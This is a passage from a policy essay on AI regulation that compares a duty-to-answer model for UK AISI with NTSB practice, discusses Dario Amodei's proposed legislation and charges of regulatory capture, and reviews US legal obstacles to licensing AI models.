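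Acceptance can also be slow. The board began calling for systems that automatically stop trains before they collide in 1970, after a crash in Connecticut. Congress required them in 2008, after a head-on collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020.

The NTSB has the power to enter an accident site, take wreckage for testing and issue subpoenas. Federal law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it safer for companies to cooperate. The board can compel access to evidence but can only advise on what happens next. An AI institute on this model would therefore need the right of access as well as the duty to answer.

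Britain already sets deadlines for responding to some official bodies. Anyone who receives a safety recommendation from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch has 90 days to explain what they have done or intend to do, and the government has two months to respond to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Extending this practice to UK AISI would take a short statute.

The deadlines would have to be much shorter for AI, because a ninety-day response period is no use when a model launches in three weeks. The law could give the developer, say, five working days to answer an urgent recommendation and require the answer before release, while giving ministers longer to respond to general advice. In the cyberattack example, the company would have to state publicly that it was releasing a model despite a known weakness, and explain why. Many companies would rather repair the safeguard than publish that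 statement. The public version would have to leave out the details of the attack.

A company willing to sign could still go ahead, so the duty to answer does not address gap VII. The institute's recommendations may also be accepted less often than the NTSB's. An accident investigator usually begins with wreckage and often with deaths, whereas a model tester is warning about something that has not happened, which ministers and companies will find easier to refuse.

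### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Support for real powers has also come from inside the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for the leading American developers. It would include:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders, and evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
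- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor

He argues that the danger depends on choices made by the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. One of those choices is whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He opposes a general pause.

The power over training goes further than anything in the EU's act, which exempts much research before release. The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the danger that UK AISI's directors raised with the prime minister. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four steps of self-improvement a year, and with a 60-day wait about six. "Much stronger" is hard to define, however, because developers improve their models continuously, and a company could divide one large step into several small ones unless the law fixed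 a way to measure them. An institute should do this measuring.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term normally describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks accuses a leading company of wanting rules that would protect it from competitors.

The worry has a sound economic basis, because compliance costs a large company about as much as a small one. If it cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of its revenue on compliance, and one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. Thresholds can largely solve this by exempting smaller developers, but they do not help a well-funded newcomer that crosses the threshold before it has many customers.

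Amodei's proposals do not all favour Anthropic. A waiting period hurts whichever company is ahead because its rivals can use the time to catch up, although it might also keep a few leaders in their current order if everyone had to wait. Government power to block training would first affect the companies with the largest models. Legislators can judge each rule by its effects, since a proposal can serve its author's interests and still be right.

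A greater danger in designing the regulator is that the industry will capture it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the industry and the administration might agree on a body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's members fund it, and it can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. An AI version could offer competitive salaries and change its rules quickly. But it would depend on money from the few companies it had to discipline, and each of the largest would provide a far greater share of its budget than a single broker does of FINRA's.

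Britain has its own reasons to watch for this. In September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he planned to keep chairing a public research funder while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic.

### The legal obstacles in the United States

Britain's Parliament could create an approval system for AI models with an ordinary act, and no court could strike the act down. The US Congress has less freedom to do this, and federal agencies have even less.

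An American agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. No federal statute requires approval for AI models in general, which is why officials fell back on export controls in June. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. An agency that based a licensing system on an old statute would probably lose in court. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the US centre might still lack the authority to do its job even with a budget as large as Britain's.

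If Congress passed a licensing law, developers could challenge it under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court allowed film licensing only if the censor acted quickly, went to court to justify a ban and got a prompt judicial decision. Two federal appeals courts treated encryption source code as protected speech, one in 1999 and the other in 2000, although the first withdrew its ruling before a rehearing.

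It is unsettled whether a model's weights count as speech. Nobody reads weights the way they might read source code, so a court could treat them as a machine. The government's case would be strongest for a rule about training or hacking ability, and weakest for one that depended on what a model might say about politics. A rule against publishing weights falls somewhere between the two, so these releases, which nobody can undo, may be among the hardest to require a license for.

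Compulsory testing is legally easier to impose than compulsory approval, but the law limits it too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that businesses must generally have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker before the government inspects their records, except in a few closely regulated industries. Trade secrets are property under the Constitution, so a law that made companies hand them over would need to protect them or risk claims for compensation. A body like FINRA would face a further problem, because a federal appeals court found in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a broker until its federal supervisor had a chance to review the decision.

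None of this rules out an American approval law. The law would have to be clearly written, with narrow technical criteria, short deadlines and a quick appeal to a judge. The administration's current system is officially voluntary, so if a developer gives in to an informal request, the courts have nothing to review.
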